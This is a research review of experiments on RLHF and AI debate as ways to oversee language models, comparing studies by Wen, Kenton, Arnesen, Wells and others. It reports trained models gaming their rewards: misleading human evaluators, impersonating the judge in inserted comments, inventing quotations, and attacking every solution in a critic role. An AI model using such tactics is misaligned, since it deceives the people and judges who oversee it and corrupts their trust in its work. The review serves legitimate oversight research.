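*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained to win approval. The model had no opponent and chose its own answer, so the setup resembles open consultancy.

In one task, the model answered a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a contest problem, and ten students had ten minutes to check it and could run it. During training, the rewards came from substitutes for these people. For the stories, an AI model trained on earlier human ratings scored each argument. For the programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot mostly checked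 programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings from Khan and colleagues' judges | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, ratings from a public chatbot comparison site | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

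After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted many more of their mistakes. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. One of those programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, yet its error was easier to find because the code was more readable.

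Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They then cut the story again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the cuts alone can't explain the original result. They retrained only one of the three setups and didn't have people judge the answers. Wen told them that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study hadn't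 seen the whole story either. But those judges did have verified quotations.

The measurements of people are still valid. They show how badly people can do against a model whose reward barely depended on the truth, which is a much worse case than ordinary training with a competent judge. The programming result is less affected, since the training cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions, but nobody has repeated the experiment without those cuts.

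### Training debaters on stories

Debaters might avoid making things up if an opponent can attack what they invent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained AI debaters to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to imitate human verdicts from the two earlier story experiments. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each one and trained the debater to prefer the speech that led to higher final judge confidence in its side.

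Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The AI judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 0.000001), although nobody told the debaters which answers were right. Trained consultants convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36% before training, but the judge became no more accurate when judging them.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, an AI judge which was not used in their training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned the trained judge's quirks.

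Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the debaters' rebuttals of each other affected the AI judge's verdicts. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with a debate. The trained debaters seem to have helped mainly by showing the judge more of a story it couldn't read.

### Training a critic against a weaker judge

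Debaters can't help in that way when the judge already has everything. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on competition mathematics with nothing hidden. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward.) Each round of training worked like this:

1. Alice solves a problem.
2. Bob reads her solution and criticises it.
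3. An AI judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own and stayed fixed during training. The correct answers served only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

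| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, as training continued past the peak, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, even as her reward kept rising. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

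To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)),

where a is the number of right answers accepted, b the number of wrong answers rejected, c the number of false acceptances and d the number of false alarms. The following invented numbers show how the reward can rise while the judge gets worse.

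| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 65 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 10 | 25 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.25 |

In runs without Bob, the critic, the model writing the solutions (Alice) learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob was present, Alice didn't learn to do this, but still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

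The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the correct answers. The researchers also trained Alice less aggressively in the runs with a critic, cutting the learning rate to a quarter and using only half of each batch to train her, which might explain some of the stability. But both players seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, so the slower training probably wasn't just delaying the same decline.

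A rebuttal helped only with a weaker judge. When the judge could not reason in private and its replies were limited to 50 words, its verdicts held up best if Alice could answer Bob. With the standard judge, her reply added nothing. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to their better AI judges when the debaters were untrained. When Alice was asked to number her steps so that the judge could check one small piece at a time, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

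It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with an AI judge. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the critic's most effective objections made no significant difference. But in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia's method only selects from what a model already writes, so it may miss tricks that appear after long training, such as impersonating the judge. Its main test also had only 28 questions.

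### The critic's word limit

In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate worked only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them, but let him reason privately at any length. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost all problems, because the AI judge favoured long texts. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This makes sense, because if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

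Kenton and colleagues concede that the limit can keep Bob from explaining subtle errors that the judge might otherwise have understood. A hundred words are enough to point out a wrong sign, but they may not be enough to show that a theorem doesn't apply if that takes a counterexample with several steps.

Bob was still dishonest. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but agreeing with Alice earned him no reward, and by the end he rarely did. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capital letters. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

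Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly accept this. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues his side whatever the facts. After training, they would keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that a limit strict enough to stop Bob's tricks may also stop some of his valid objections.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the AI judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Bob could often identify a wrong solution, so much of the difficulty was in convincing the judge that it was wrong.

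### When the critic attacks everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a similar experiment, in which they trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, again with an AI judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the proposer, then called the solution wrong in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

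A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution is then six times as likely to be rewarded, so the proposer learns to be right. But a mathematician who relied on these verdicts would throw out 70% of the correct manuscripts. A protocol can therefore help train a model even if its verdicts can't be relied on to check a particular answer.

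| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | Harder, with about a third unsolved at the start |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B, with shortened reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker AI judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Maximum length of a critique | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge during training | Rejected more right answers | Verdicts stayed reliable for much longer |

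Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the easier problems, which they think led Wells's team to weaken the debaters. When most solutions are correct, the critic has few real errors to find and can win only by attacking good work. The length of the critiques may matter as much, since the critic also ended up fooling the judge in Kenton's runs without a word limit. Speaking last can't fully explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton's main experiment. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

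### Would the results carry over to people?

None of these studies trained debaters on live verdicts from people or showed the trained debaters' arguments to people afterwards. Kenton and colleagues mention no such work in their review of earlier research. Perhaps the closest case is OpenAI's 2019 work, in which the debaters who adapted to human judges were themselves people.

Training debaters directly on human verdicts may not be practical. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that an AI system's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to judge quickly. They expect people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results while an AI model does the judging. That model would have to agree with careful people even about arguments that debaters have adapted to it. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters did equally well with a second judge, which is encouraging, but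 both judges were versions of GPT-4.

People would also have to respond better to real objections than to bluffs. A person probably wouldn't be fooled by a solution written as if by the judge, and capital letters might annoy her more than convince her. But she might accept a series of confident technical objections that she has no time to check. A word limit that works for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could also be too strict or too loose for her.

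The task also matters. A final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, but Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions. Their judge and debaters came from the same family of models, and a person and a much more capable AI system may misunderstand each other in quite different ways than two related models do. Carro and colleagues still consider it an open challenge to stop debaters from exploiting the judge.

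Researchers could test part of this without any new training. They could save copies of the debaters from several points in training, have people judge debates between them, and count false acceptances and false alarms at each stage. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 79% would take about 1,700 human judgements per copy. If the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% after it, as in Wen and colleagues' first setup, only about 65 wrong answers per copy would be needed to detect the change.
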